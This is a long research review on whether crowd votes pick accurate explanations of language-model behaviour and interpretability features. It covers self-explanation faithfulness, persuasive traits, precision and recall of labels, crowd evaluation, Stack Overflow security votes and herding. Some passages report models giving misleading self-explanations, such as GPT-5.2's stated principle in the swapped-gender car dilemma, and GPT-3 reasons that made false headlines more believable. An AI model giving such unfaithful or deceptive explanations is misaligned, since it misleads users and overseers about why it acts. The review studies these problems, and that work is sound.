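Two studies from 2026 are more favourable to the explanations that language models give of their own answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on tasks such as judging from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models predicted what each would answer about a similar patient, with and without its explanation of the first answer. The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

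gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains from 11% to 37%.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rates they give include 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for the very small Qwen 3 0.6B, with most of the larger models between 6% and 8%. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The explanation is clear and appeals to a familiar principle, so it could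 easily have won a vote.

The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The unrelated model had no access to the first model's reasoning, so it could only offer a likely reason for the answer. The substitutes still produced 88% to 95% of the gain from the real explanations. For familiar kinds of decision, a good guess from outside can therefore help people predict a model's behaviour nearly as well as the model's own account. This suggests that plausibility and accuracy often go together when models decide in ways readers would expect. It also makes successful prediction only weak evidence that an explanation came from knowledge of the model's inner workings.

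Explanations seem to help people predict a model's answers less than they help language models do so. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions and had them predict its answers to altered versions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Two language models doing the same task over a wider set of explanations improved by about 15 and 30 percentage points. The volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that rise may have come from seeing the same question a second time, but it is large compared with the gain in accuracy. In some cases a convincing detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. For example, one volunteer reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous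 jobs, the model would judge police work dangerous.

These findings don't overturn the result of Chen and colleagues, because the 2026 studies compare having an explanation with having none, while Chen and colleagues tested whether people could tell better explanations from worse ones. Every explanation on a list could be useful even if the ratings didn't show which was most useful. Choosing badly does matter less in light of the newer results, since an explanation picked at random would usually help a reader somewhat. Neither 2026 study collected plausibility ratings, so it is unknown whether readers would have rated the highly misleading explanations lower. The 2023 correlation also comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and may not hold for later models.

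### Ratings of feature explanations

People rating an explanation of a feature can usually check it against examples that activate the feature, so their ratings should be more accurate than those in the 2023 experiment, except when competing explanations fit the examples equally well. But they can't assume that a feature will follow familiar reasons, whereas a model's judgments about heart disease often do.

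Few researchers have compared people's ratings of feature explanations with any test. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), for which contractors wrote and evaluated explanations of neurons. The researchers also gave each explanation a *simulation score*, the same kind of automatic score as in the Neuronpedia game. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, they confirmed that people prefer explanations with high scores. They were checking for explanations that predicted well but made no sense to a human reader. The finding suggests that, for features, plausibility and input faithfulness tend to go together. But people who prefer good explanations to bad ones overall could still be unable to pick the best of several good ones.

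*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) provides a second comparison. Five of its authors rated neuron descriptions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written from several different prompts, shown in no fixed order to avoid favouring one prompt. The researchers also tested the prompts on 19 puzzles with known correct explanations, scoring each description by how close its meaning was to the correct one. A prompt called Summary came first in the ratings and did better on the puzzles than both the original prompt and one called Highlight. With GPT-3.5, however, raters preferred Highlight to the original prompt, though the two did equally well on the puzzles (0.841 and 0.842). The researchers used specialist raters because they thought the task too difficult for a crowd. The study compares whole prompts, not rival explanations of one neuron.

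In comments on Neuronpedia, individual users disagreed with the scores given to explanations. One wrote, "I wrote the current top-scored explanation but nonnovino's is better". Another complained that GPT's explanation was incorrect but had earned more points, and a third thought the top-scoring explanation was "accurate by overgeneralizing". The comments don't show whether the users or the scores were right.

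Other studies have had people test explanations without rating them. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), annotators read an explanation and picked which of two texts activated the feature, and in *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), crowd workers marked which inputs contained a given concept. Either method could provide accuracy scores to compare with people's ratings, provided it used enough texts. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) applied an automatic scorer to 105 Neuronpedia explanations of 49 features, using ten passages for each feature. When the researchers split the passages in half, a different explanation scored best in each half for between a quarter and a third of the features.

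## What makes an explanation persuasive

Chen and colleagues' raters shared some standard for a good explanation, but it was not predictive accuracy. Psychologists have studied which traits persuade people in explanations of everyday events and scientific findings, and more recently in text written by AI.

A persuasive trait may still be a sign of truth. That depends on how often it occurs in accurate explanations and how often in inaccurate ones:

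odds of accuracy, given the trait = odds beforehand × P(trait | accurate) / P(trait | inaccurate)

Suppose that 60% of accurate explanations are simple but only 30% of inaccurate ones are. Learning that an explanation is simple then doubles the odds that it is accurate, and voters who like simplicity will do better than chance. If the two percentages were equal, simplicity would carry no information about accuracy. Experimenters often make a trait equally common in both groups, for example by adding the same sentence to good and bad explanations. They can then establish that the sentence persuades people whether or not the explanation is good, but not how often such sentences accompany good explanations elsewhere.

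### Simple or complex

The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*, a commentary by the psychologist Ulrike Hahn, discusses a study by Zemla and colleagues (2017). The study used real explanations from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations and users vote on the answers. The researchers chose eight questions about history, public health, law and social policy, with three answers to each, and collected their own ratings. Each of 235 people read one answer, rated how good an explanation it was, and then rated it on 20 other attributes.

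People gave higher ratings to explanations that were coherent (a correlation of 0.82 with perceived quality) and articulate (0.79), and lower ratings to those they thought had gaps (−0.65). Fit with what the reader already knew had a weaker correlation with perceived quality (0.47). People also gave higher ratings to explanations they thought were true, but their ratings of how credible and relevant the evidence was did not significantly predict perceived quality. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 24 explanations.

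Explanations that named more separate causes also did better (0.64), as did longer ones (0.60). To test directly whether extra causes helped, Zemla and colleagues wrote two explanations with different causes for each of six new questions, and made a third by joining them. Of 90 people, 75 gave the joined versions higher ratings on average. But a joined explanation is wrong if either half is wrong. If two independent causes are each 80% likely to be real, the chance that both are real is 64%. One explanation attributed China's population growth partly to a falling death rate, although the rate had risen slightly since the one-child policy began. Zemla and colleagues suspect that readers assumed the causes were real.

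In her commentary, Hahn defends the readers on the grounds that several arguments can make a stronger case than one, as a matter of good reasoning as well as psychology. Someone who asks why a population is growing presumably wants all the main reasons, and an answer that gives only one is incomplete.

An earlier experiment by Lombrozo (2007) found that people prefer simple explanations. *Easy Explanations or Elaborate Elucidations?* (Lim, 2018) describes the task, in which participants had to explain why an alien had sore "minttels" and purple spots. A single disease could cause both symptoms, or two other diseases could cause one each. Participants preferred the single disease. This preference is partly reasonable. If each disease independently affects one alien in 50, only one in 2,500 will have both of the others, so the single disease is 50 times as likely. But participants had been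 given the probabilities, and they switched to the pair only when it was at least ten times more probable.

Lim reconciles the two results by proposing that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the thing it explains. This was supported by a series of experiments in which people predicted how complex a satisfying explanation would be, wrote explanations and judged other people's. Zemla and colleagues' participants did expect several causes before they read anything. However, they also rated explanations highly when these contained more causes than expected, and they never rated two explanations joined together below either one alone. They seem to have liked extra causes more than they sought the right number.

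### Irrelevant brain science

In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested how people respond to scientific-sounding material that explains nothing. One item was the "curse of knowledge", the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, while the bad one only restated the finding. Some versions of each added that brain scans linked the effect to circuitry in the frontal lobe. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports that this addition raised ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not among 48 experts. The experts also found good explanations less satisfying when the brain-scan information was added.

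Adding neuroscience also made the explanations longer. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) measured the effects of neuroscience and length separately. On a scale from −3 to +3, good explanations scored 0.71 points higher than bad ones, explanations with neuroscience 0.23 higher than those without, and long explanations 0.22 higher than short ones. Technical terms such as "parietal lobe" did not raise ratings more than a plain mention of brain scans did.

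Soundness thus had about three times the effect of either decoration. The main example in the earlier selection model used the opposite ratio, giving plausibility three times the weight of faithfulness. The two ratios are only loosely comparable, because the one measured here depends on how bad the researchers made the bad explanations. Readers can also spot a circular explanation from its text alone, but may see nothing wrong in the text of an incorrect feature explanation.

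Weisberg and colleagues then ran an experiment similar to a vote. About 260 people saw a good and a bad explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one, or answered that both were equal. They chose the good one in 72.0% of trials when both explanations mentioned the brain, 63.5% when neither did, and 51.7% when only the bad one did. Most of this drop came from undergraduates, with little change among the online workers who made up the other half of the sample.

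Even when only the bad explanation mentioned the brain, people chose the good one slightly more than half the time. But the difference between conditions has a large effect on a small group's vote. If eleven people voted independently at these rates, and "both are equal" counted against the good explanation, a majority would support it about 82% of the time when neither explanation mentioned the brain and about 55% of the time when only the bad one did.

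Replications support a modest persuasive effect of irrelevant neuroscience that depends on the audience. Väth and colleagues had 430 people with varying expertise rate explanations of 18 findings. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20 on the same seven-point scale, and irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among the less expert. People with more expertise were not significantly better at telling good explanations from bad, and some experienced academics gave high ratings to mere restatements of the finding. In a classroom version with 887 students and a single finding, the good explanation scored clearly higher without neuroscience (0.83 on a scale from −2 to +2) than with it (0.28).

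Pictures persuade people less than words do. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found that a brain image had little or no effect. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments by Bennett and McLaughlin, cited by Väth and colleagues, found that neuroscience had an average effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was stronger when the same people could compare material with and without the neuroscience, which matters for voting because voters nearly always compare.

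### Length and false reasons in AI text

Extra length also makes AI-written text more persuasive. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people estimated the chance that a language model's answer to a question was right. Each answer came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words), or just a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Participants were more confident in the answer when the text was longer. The data were 25 times as probable if long and short explanations differed in their effect as if they did not, and the evidence that short explanations raised confidence more than the bare phrase was even stronger.

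The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, a person reading long explanations would be more confident in the right one 54% of the time, compared with 57% for a person reading the bare phrases and 50% for guessing. The difference between 54% and 57% is small enough to be due to chance.

Expressions of certainty also affected people's confidence, but they were uninformative only because the experiment assigned them without regard to accuracy. People's judgements became a better guide to which answers were right when the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, "I am not sure" appeared when the model gave its answer a low probability.

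*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect of false or misleading reasons. Its 1,192 participants rated the truth of news headlines or trivia statements on a five-point scale, received a verdict from an AI system, and could then revise their rating. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. When GPT-3 also supplied a reason, these shifts grew by 0.32 and 0.72 points. One such reason supported a false headline with details of a nationwide bus tour that would stop in Raleigh.

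Deceptive explanations also moved people's ratings further than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones, although the two kinds were similar in length, reading level and tone. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotion may be responsible. But the measure may be biased towards deceptive explanations, because someone who first rates a true headline 4 can go up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one. Comparing wrong verdicts with and without reasons gives better evidence that a false explanation can persuade.

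### When persuasive traits are signs of truth

People do notice some faults in explanations. In the same experiment, deceptive explanations for false headlines were 0.35 points less effective when the reason would not have supported the verdict even if true. Readers in nearly all these studies also preferred sound explanations to empty ones overall.

Coherence, simplicity and breadth can also be good reasons to believe an explanation. In *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, Tešić and Hahn (2023) discuss inference to the best explanation, which treats the quality of an explanation as a reason to believe it. If the cheese in the basement is gone and there is a small hole in the wall, a mouse would explain both facts, which is a reason to think there was one. In their experiments, giving an explanation also made the explainer seem more reliable, which in turn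 raised confidence in the claim. This is sensible if people who can explain things usually know more about them, but a language model can produce a fluent explanation of almost anything.

For features, fit with the activating examples is the most useful of these signs, and it is stronger evidence when the explanation is more specific. If one passage in five mentions a town, the chance that ten unrelated passages all fit "mentions a town" is about one in ten million. If a reader could find something emotional in eight passages out of ten, the chance that ten unrelated passages all fit "emotional language" is about 11%. A voter who gives both explanations equal credit for fitting every example overrates the vaguer one.

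### Labels of a few words

None of these experiments used feature explanations, so applying their results to such short labels is an inference. Length and narrative should matter less for labels, which have no room for a hundred words of reasoning or a story. Even the bare phrases in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment were typically nine words long. A few extra words might still make one label look more thorough than the others, or just clumsier.

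Naming may matter more. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people prefer explanations that add an empty label for the thing explained. A theme such as "emotional language" names what the examples seem to share, which may feel like understanding to a voter even if it doesn't specify which texts activate the feature.

A preference for deeper explanations could also mislead voters. In Weisberg's experiments, an explanation that only restated the finding counted as bad. But a feature explanation is supposed to describe a pattern, so "occurrences of the word 'vote'" may be exactly right. Voters who expect an explanation to go beyond what they can already see may find this one too obvious and choose one about democracy instead.

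The likely advantages and handicaps differ between three kinds of label:

| Label | Likely appeal | Likely handicap | Accurate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Emotional language" | Familiar, and a single idea | Hard to prove wrong from a few examples | The feature responds to emotional text in general |
| "Second token of a word" | One exact rule for words that share no meaning | Unfamiliar to people who don't know how models split words | Position within the word determines the activation |
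| "Towns near Berlin, or the letter c inside a word" | Covers both groups of examples | The parts seem unrelated | The neuron responds to both |

Voters' reactions to the token label are hard to predict. It sounds technical, which could attract novices as neuroscience did, but in Weisberg's experiments technical terms added nothing once an explanation had mentioned the brain. Voters who know about tokens would see a simple rule, while others might see no explanation at all. Voters who can see which model wrote an explanation may also give more credit to a newer model.

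The either-or label is probably at the greatest disadvantage. Zemla and colleagues' participants liked explanations with several causes, but those causes all contributed to a single outcome. Berlin's towns and the letter c are unrelated, so the label lacks the coherence that those participants rewarded most. A voter might reasonably take it for two failed guesses. Lim's matching idea suggests that people would accept a complex label if they saw that the neuron itself was complex, but they would first have to see both kinds of example.

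For a feature with only one meaning, the same preference for coherence would help voters reject bad explanations. This preference should therefore do more harm on pages about single neurons than on pages about SAE features, to the extent that SAEs separate meanings.

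## What the evidence shown to voters can reveal

Even voters who care only about accuracy have to judge it from the evidence they are shown. In the Neuronpedia game, this was mainly a list of the texts on which a neuron was most active. These texts can show that an explanation is too narrow, but they rarely show that it is too broad.

### Labels that are too broad

Two quantities describe how well an explanation matches the texts that activate a feature:

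recall = (texts that fit the explanation and activate the feature) / (all texts that activate the feature)

precision = (texts that fit the explanation and activate the feature) / (all texts that fit the explanation)

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) defines precision and recall for explanations of neurons in language models and measures them for GPT-4's explanations. A voter who looks at ten activating texts and counts how many fit an explanation is estimating its recall. To estimate precision, the voter would also need texts that fit the explanation but don't activate the feature, which a list of activating texts doesn't include.

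Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the problem with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron is active only on the pets.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 |

Someone who sees only the three pictures that activate the neuron can reject "dog" and "cat", but "animal" fits as well as "pet".

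The same thing can happen with text. Suppose a feature is active on "2000" and nothing else, and someone explains it as "2000 and 2001". Every activating text contains "2000", so the explanation has perfect recall. If the two years are equally common, its precision is only 50%. To discover the error, a voter has to see "2001" fail to activate the feature. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that five random texts include at least one such text is

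1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

A voter who read twenty random texts would have about a 2% chance of finding the error. Twenty is the number of non-activating texts that EleutherAI draws for each feature in one of its automatic tests. To have an even chance, the voter would need to read 693 random texts. One of the top examples might mention both years, with only "2000" marked as active, but a voter can't count on that.

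A careful voter can infer little from the absence of "2001", because the page shows the strongest examples, not random ones. A feature that responds to both years, but slightly more strongly to "2000", could produce the same ten texts, and then the broader label would be correct. If the texts were chosen at random, the absence would be strong evidence for the narrower label. A feature that responded equally to both years would produce ten random texts all about 2000 only about once in a thousand times.

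Broadening an explanation never makes it fit fewer of the examples. Voters who reward only fit therefore have no reason to prefer "pet" to "animal", and may prefer "animal" whenever they are unsure about one of the pictures. This is one way the more convincing explanation of a feature could be the less accurate one.

### Why a few random texts add little

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring explanations, using neurons in image and language models. To imitate a label that was too broad, they took the correct concept for a neuron and randomly marked more inputs as containing it, doubling the number of marked inputs. A reliable score should then fall, but recall didn't fall for any neuron. When they instead removed half the correct marks, to imitate a label that was too narrow, recall fell for 98.7% of neurons.

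They also tried mixing the two kinds of evidence, with 25 inputs from the most strongly activating 0.2% and 25 chosen at random. On this sample, the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept fell for only about 60% of neurons when the label became too broad. When they didn't oversample strong examples, it fell for 99.9%.

The researchers attribute most such failures to rarity. In simulations of neurons active on more than a tenth of inputs, every score except recall detected the broader label, but for rarer neurons many scores hardly changed. SAE features can be as rare as the "vote" feature described earlier, so a few random texts would almost never include a near miss.

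Feature pages can offer other kinds of evidence. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a post about having a language model investigate features, describes a researcher using Neuronpedia to look at the top examples, samples from other levels of activation, and the output tokens that the feature promotes. Examples with weaker activation could reveal that a neuron responds to the letter c as well as to towns near Berlin. The promoted tokens could suggest an effect on the output that the input examples do not. But neither shows voters a text that fits the explanation without activating the feature.

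A voter could settle the earlier example in seconds by typing "2001" into Neuronpedia's live test, but would first have to suspect that the label was wrong. A platform could instead search for near misses itself and show them on the page.

### Asking people what is in the picture

Oikarinen, Yan, Weng and Akshay Kulkarni have also shown how a crowd can help to measure precision and recall together. They posted the study in 2025 as *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026 as *Beyond Top Activations*. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw an explanation such as "ground beetle" and 15 images, and selected the images that contained a ground beetle. They didn't need to know anything about the neuron or judge whether the explanation was good, whereas workers in earlier studies rated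 how well an explanation matched a neuron's top images.

The researchers then compared the workers' answers with the neuron's activations, using the correlation

ρ = average of (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σₐ × σ_c)

where aᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i, cᵢ is the probability that the image contains the concept, ā and c̄ are the averages over all images, and σₐ and σ_c are the standard deviations. Unlike recall, the correlation falls when a label covers images that don't activate the neuron. If the feature for "2000" were simply on or off, the label "2000" would score 1 and "2000 and 2001" would score about 0.71.

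Measuring this directly is expensive, since having three workers check all 50,000 images in the researchers' collection for one explanation would cost about $600. A small random sample is cheaper but may not include the concept at all. Workers also make mistakes, at a rate the researchers first estimated at 13%. If only one of a thousand images shows a beetle, a worker with that error rate would wrongly select about 130 of the others. If three workers made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 95% of the time but would still wrongly select about 46 images. When a concept is rare, errors can therefore outnumber the real examples even if voting produces the high share of correct answers that Condorcet's theorem predicts.

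The researchers reduced the cost in two ways. First, they used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a phrase, to choose more informative images. The chance of choosing an image was roughly proportional to the size of

(activation relative to average) × (SigLIP's estimate relative to average)

The final calculation gave less weight to images that were more likely to be chosen, so that the choice of images did not bias the result.

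Second, they used Bayes' rule to combine the workers' answers with an initial estimate of whether the concept was present. If a concept has a 1% chance of appearing in an image, and two workers with a 13% error rate both select it, the odds become

(0.01 / 0.99) × (0.87 / 0.13)² ≈ 0.45

This is a probability of about 31%, whereas a simple vote would have treated the concept as certainly present.

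In the 2025 version, the researchers estimated that these methods cut the cost of evaluating 1,000 explanations from about $108,000 to $720, with two workers checking each of 90 images per explanation. For the conference version, they ran a larger validation test and found an error rate of about 23%. They doubled the number of images, used three workers for each, and revised their estimate to about $90,000 without the methods and $2,160 with them.

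The explanations came from five automatic methods, each applied to 100 neurons in each of two image-recognition models. The average correlations in the conference version were:

| Method | How it finds an explanation | Ratings combined with SigLIP's estimates | Ratings without SigLIP's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts to the whole range of activations | 0.213 | 0.114 |
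| CLIP-Dissect | Uses an image-and-text model to match concepts to activations | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | Chooses the category label that best separates high from low activations | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | Has a language model examine, create and edit images | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Has a language model describe the top images | 0.104 | 0.085 |

Linear Explanations won, even though the researchers limited it to one concept per neuron. They think it won because it was the only method designed to explain the full range of activations. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect focused on the images that activated each neuron most, so their descriptions were often too specific to cover weaker activations.

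The size of the win is less certain. Linear Explanations used SigLIP's labels to find its concepts, so combining the ratings with SigLIP's estimates may favour it. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that without those estimates, Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect could be due to chance, though it still did significantly better than the other three methods. Oikarinen and Weng had also developed both leading methods.

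All the average correlations are low. One neuron responded to both trains and invertebrates, which no single concept could describe well. In a separate automatic evaluation of the older model, allowing Linear Explanations to combine several concepts raised the method's average score from 0.24 to 0.38, so an awkward list of concepts can be more accurate than a single one.

The study supports the view that ordinary people can help measure input faithfulness if they answer the right question. It also follows Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against asking people how good an explanation is, because the workers judged only the images. Being persuasive therefore didn't help an explanation, unless its wording led workers to apply it too generously.

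Crowd workers' ratings alone became as accurate as SigLIP alone only after about 800 ratings per explanation. The researchers estimate that rating 15 images takes 15 seconds, so 800 ratings would take about 13 minutes. Agreement between workers was also low, at 0.27 for one model and 0.19 for the other on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the validation test, the workers scored 0.40, while three of the researchers rating the same neurons scored 0.77. The researchers warn that a crowd without specialist knowledge might still favour simpler descriptions.

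These were image models, and recognising a beetle is probably easier than deciding whether a passage "introduces a qualification". The researchers also suggest that top examples may be more informative for SAE features than for neurons. The 2025 version didn't collect ratings based on top images for the same explanations, so it can't show how often those ratings would have chosen a different winner.

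### Votes on code that works but isn't safe

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Readers vote answers up or down, and an answer's score depends on both. Researchers have compared these real votes with the security of the code in the answers, which most voters couldn't easily see. A programmer who tries a piece of code soon learns whether it runs, but may not notice that it is insecure.

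Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, examined 1,429 answers containing security-related Java code. Using known rules for safe code, they classified 785 as secure and 644 as insecure. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones.

One common mistake shows how this could happen. A program that connects to a website should check the site's certificate, which helps prove that the site isn't an impostor. When the check fails, the program reports an error. Many answers removed the error by making the program trust every certificate. The code then worked but no longer protected the user. Of 32 near-identical answers containing this sort of code, one included a warning against using it in a finished product, six had comments about the vulnerability, and the other 25 had no warning.

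The average scores, 14 for insecure answers and 5 for secure ones, make voting look worse than the rest of the data do. A test comparing the ranks of the scores found no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.97), and a few very popular insecure answers could have produced the gap in the averages. Insecure answers did score significantly higher in one of the five security categories, random number generation, but that category had only about 30 answers, and p = 0.04 is weak evidence when five categories are tested. The votes therefore seem to have carried almost no information about security, rather than consistently favouring insecure code.

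Insecure answers may have scored higher partly because more people saw them. Discussions containing them had nearly twice as many views on average, and more readers usually means more votes. Dividing the average scores by the average views reduces the gap from a factor of 2.8 to about 1.4. This correction is rough because Stack Overflow counts views of a whole discussion, and a popular answer may itself attract some of those views.

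Insecure answers also tended to be slightly older, which gave them longer to collect votes. Some were reasonable advice when posted. Of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009, six used a method called MD5 and four used an old version of the TLS security protocol. Chen, Fischer and colleagues date the discovery that these were unsafe to 2011 and 2012, so early voters could hardly have known.

The person who asks a question can accept one answer, and unlike a score, this choice doesn't grow as more people view the answer. Askers accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones, so their choices were no better a guide to security than the votes.

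The study compared answers to many questions, whereas people voting on feature explanations choose between rival explanations of one feature. When the same question had both secure and insecure answers, readers may sometimes have preferred the secure one. The study also used data from a single period. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six other security studies of the site with newer data and got significantly different results for four. The two that held up were both about the misuse of Java's cryptography tools. That is close to the subject of the 2019 study, but it doesn't establish whether that study's findings about votes would hold up.

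Experts can show other voters a hidden fault. In one discussion, the asker had accepted a 2011 answer that used an insecure encryption method. Commenters later pointed out the weakness, and someone posted a secure alternative in 2013. A Neuronpedia user could do the same for a feature explanation by testing "2001" and posting the result, but earlier voters would have voted without that evidence.

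## What happens when voters see earlier votes

Unlike people in the rating experiments, voters on a website often know what others thought of an explanation, because the site displays a running total beside each option and may put the most popular one at the top. Neuronpedia's game showed players the existing explanations before they answered, and two players worried about this. *Herding* means agreeing with earlier judgements because one has seen them. Voters who herd are not independent, so Condorcet's theorem no longer implies that a large majority will probably be right.

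No published experiment appears to have tested for herding in votes on feature explanations. The evidence on herding comes from news comments, songs, and answers to questions.

### One false vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran an experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. They chose comments at random, gave some one upvote and others one downvote, and left the rest alone. According to MIT News, the experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments. Because the choice was random, the comments that received an added vote were on average no better or worse than the others.

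A false upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment, and it raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. False downvotes had no such lasting effect. Some viewers added downvotes, but others responded with upvotes, and the two reactions cancelled out in the long run, according to Taylor's blog post about the results, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*. Duncan Watts, a sociologist who was not involved in the study, suggested that users of this site might simply have been inclined to upvote.

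Neuronpedia's players could not downvote, so they could counter an undeserved vote only by voting for a rival explanation. The game therefore had no direct way to correct a false upvote, the kind of false vote that lasted on the news site.

A false vote could raise a rating by changing people's opinions or by attracting people who would have voted up anyway. Taylor writes that the false votes led more people to vote, but that there was little sign that they attracted people more inclined to vote up. He and his colleagues concluded that changed opinions explain at least part of the effect.

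The effect also varied by subject. Upvotes attracted more upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT, general news or "fun". This split has no obvious pattern, so the IT result is at most weak evidence that people herd less on technical matters. Nobody knows which group feature explanations would resemble.

### The same songs in eight worlds

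Muchnik and colleagues could measure the average effect of a false vote, but each comment had only one voting history. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) gave the same songs several histories at once. The study's website, Music Lab, let 14,341 participants listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where people also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

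They ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world. The first time, every participant saw the songs in a different random order. The second time, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top.

The researchers measured a song's success by its market share m, meaning its share of all downloads in that world. They measured inequality between songs with the Gini coefficient

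G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S × Σₖ mₖ)

where S is the number of songs. G is 0 if all songs are equally popular and close to 1 if a single song gets every download. To measure a song's unpredictability, they took the difference between its market shares in two worlds and averaged this over all 28 pairs of worlds. With only three worlds, a song that won 1%, 4% and 7% of downloads would have differences of 3, 3 and 6 points, and so an unpredictability of 4 points.

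Visible download counts made the songs' success more unequal and less predictable, and both effects were larger when the site sorted songs by popularity. Success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues report that "any other result was possible".

The researchers judged which songs were "best" by their market share among the participants who saw no counts. That makes sense for songs, because there is no correct answer about which one is best. The equivalent for a feature explanation is the share of votes it would win if nobody saw anyone else's vote, which is close to "appeal" in the earlier selection model. Appeal combines plausibility and faithfulness. An experiment like Music Lab can therefore measure how far visible votes move a ranking away from people's separate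 judgements, but not whether those judgements were right.

Later analysis suggests that the counts affected what people listened to more than what they liked. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) separated the decision to try a song from the decision to download it, and found that social influence affected only the first. Such an effect would make little difference on a page with two short explanations, since everyone can read both. It could matter more when checking takes effort, because a voter who is willing to type one or two test sentences into Neuronpedia might use them on the explanation that is already winning.

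### What copying does to a count

A simple model shows how large a lead can result from copying. Suppose two explanations are equally good and have one vote each. Every new voter copies earlier voters, choosing each explanation with a probability equal to its current share of the votes.

The first new voter chooses explanation A with probability 1/2. If that happens, A has two of the three votes, so the next voter chooses it with probability 2/3, and the one after that with probability 3/4. The chance that A wins all three new votes is

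1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

The chances that it wins two, one or none of them are also 1/4 each. Every possible split is equally likely, however many new votes there are. In the long run A's share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, so the leader ends with at least two thirds of the votes in two thirds of runs. If 98 new voters tossed coins instead of copying, the leader would reach two thirds in only about one run in a thousand. Someone would probably take a count of 70 to 30 for a clear verdict, but copying often produces such a count between two equal explanations.

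Real crowds also include people who make up their own minds. *Two kinds of Phase transitions in a Voting model* (Hisakado and Mori, 2012) analyzes a vote in which some people copy earlier votes in proportion to the count and others ignore it. However few the independent voters are, the vote shares eventually settle where they would if only those people had voted. When half or more of the voters copy, the shares settle more slowly than they would if everyone voted independently.

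The delay can be very long. Let c be the proportion of voters who copy, and let the gap be the difference between an explanation's current share and the share that independent voters would give it. If people have already cast n votes, the next vote changes the expected gap to

new gap = old gap × (1 − (1 − c) / (n + 1))

Suppose independent voters choose the better of two explanations 60% of the time, but the first three votes happen to go to the worse one. The table gives the total number of votes needed for the worse explanation's expected share to fall to 50%.

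| Proportion of voters who copy | Total votes needed |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| A quarter | 34 |
| Half | 117 |
| Four fifths | about 26,500 |

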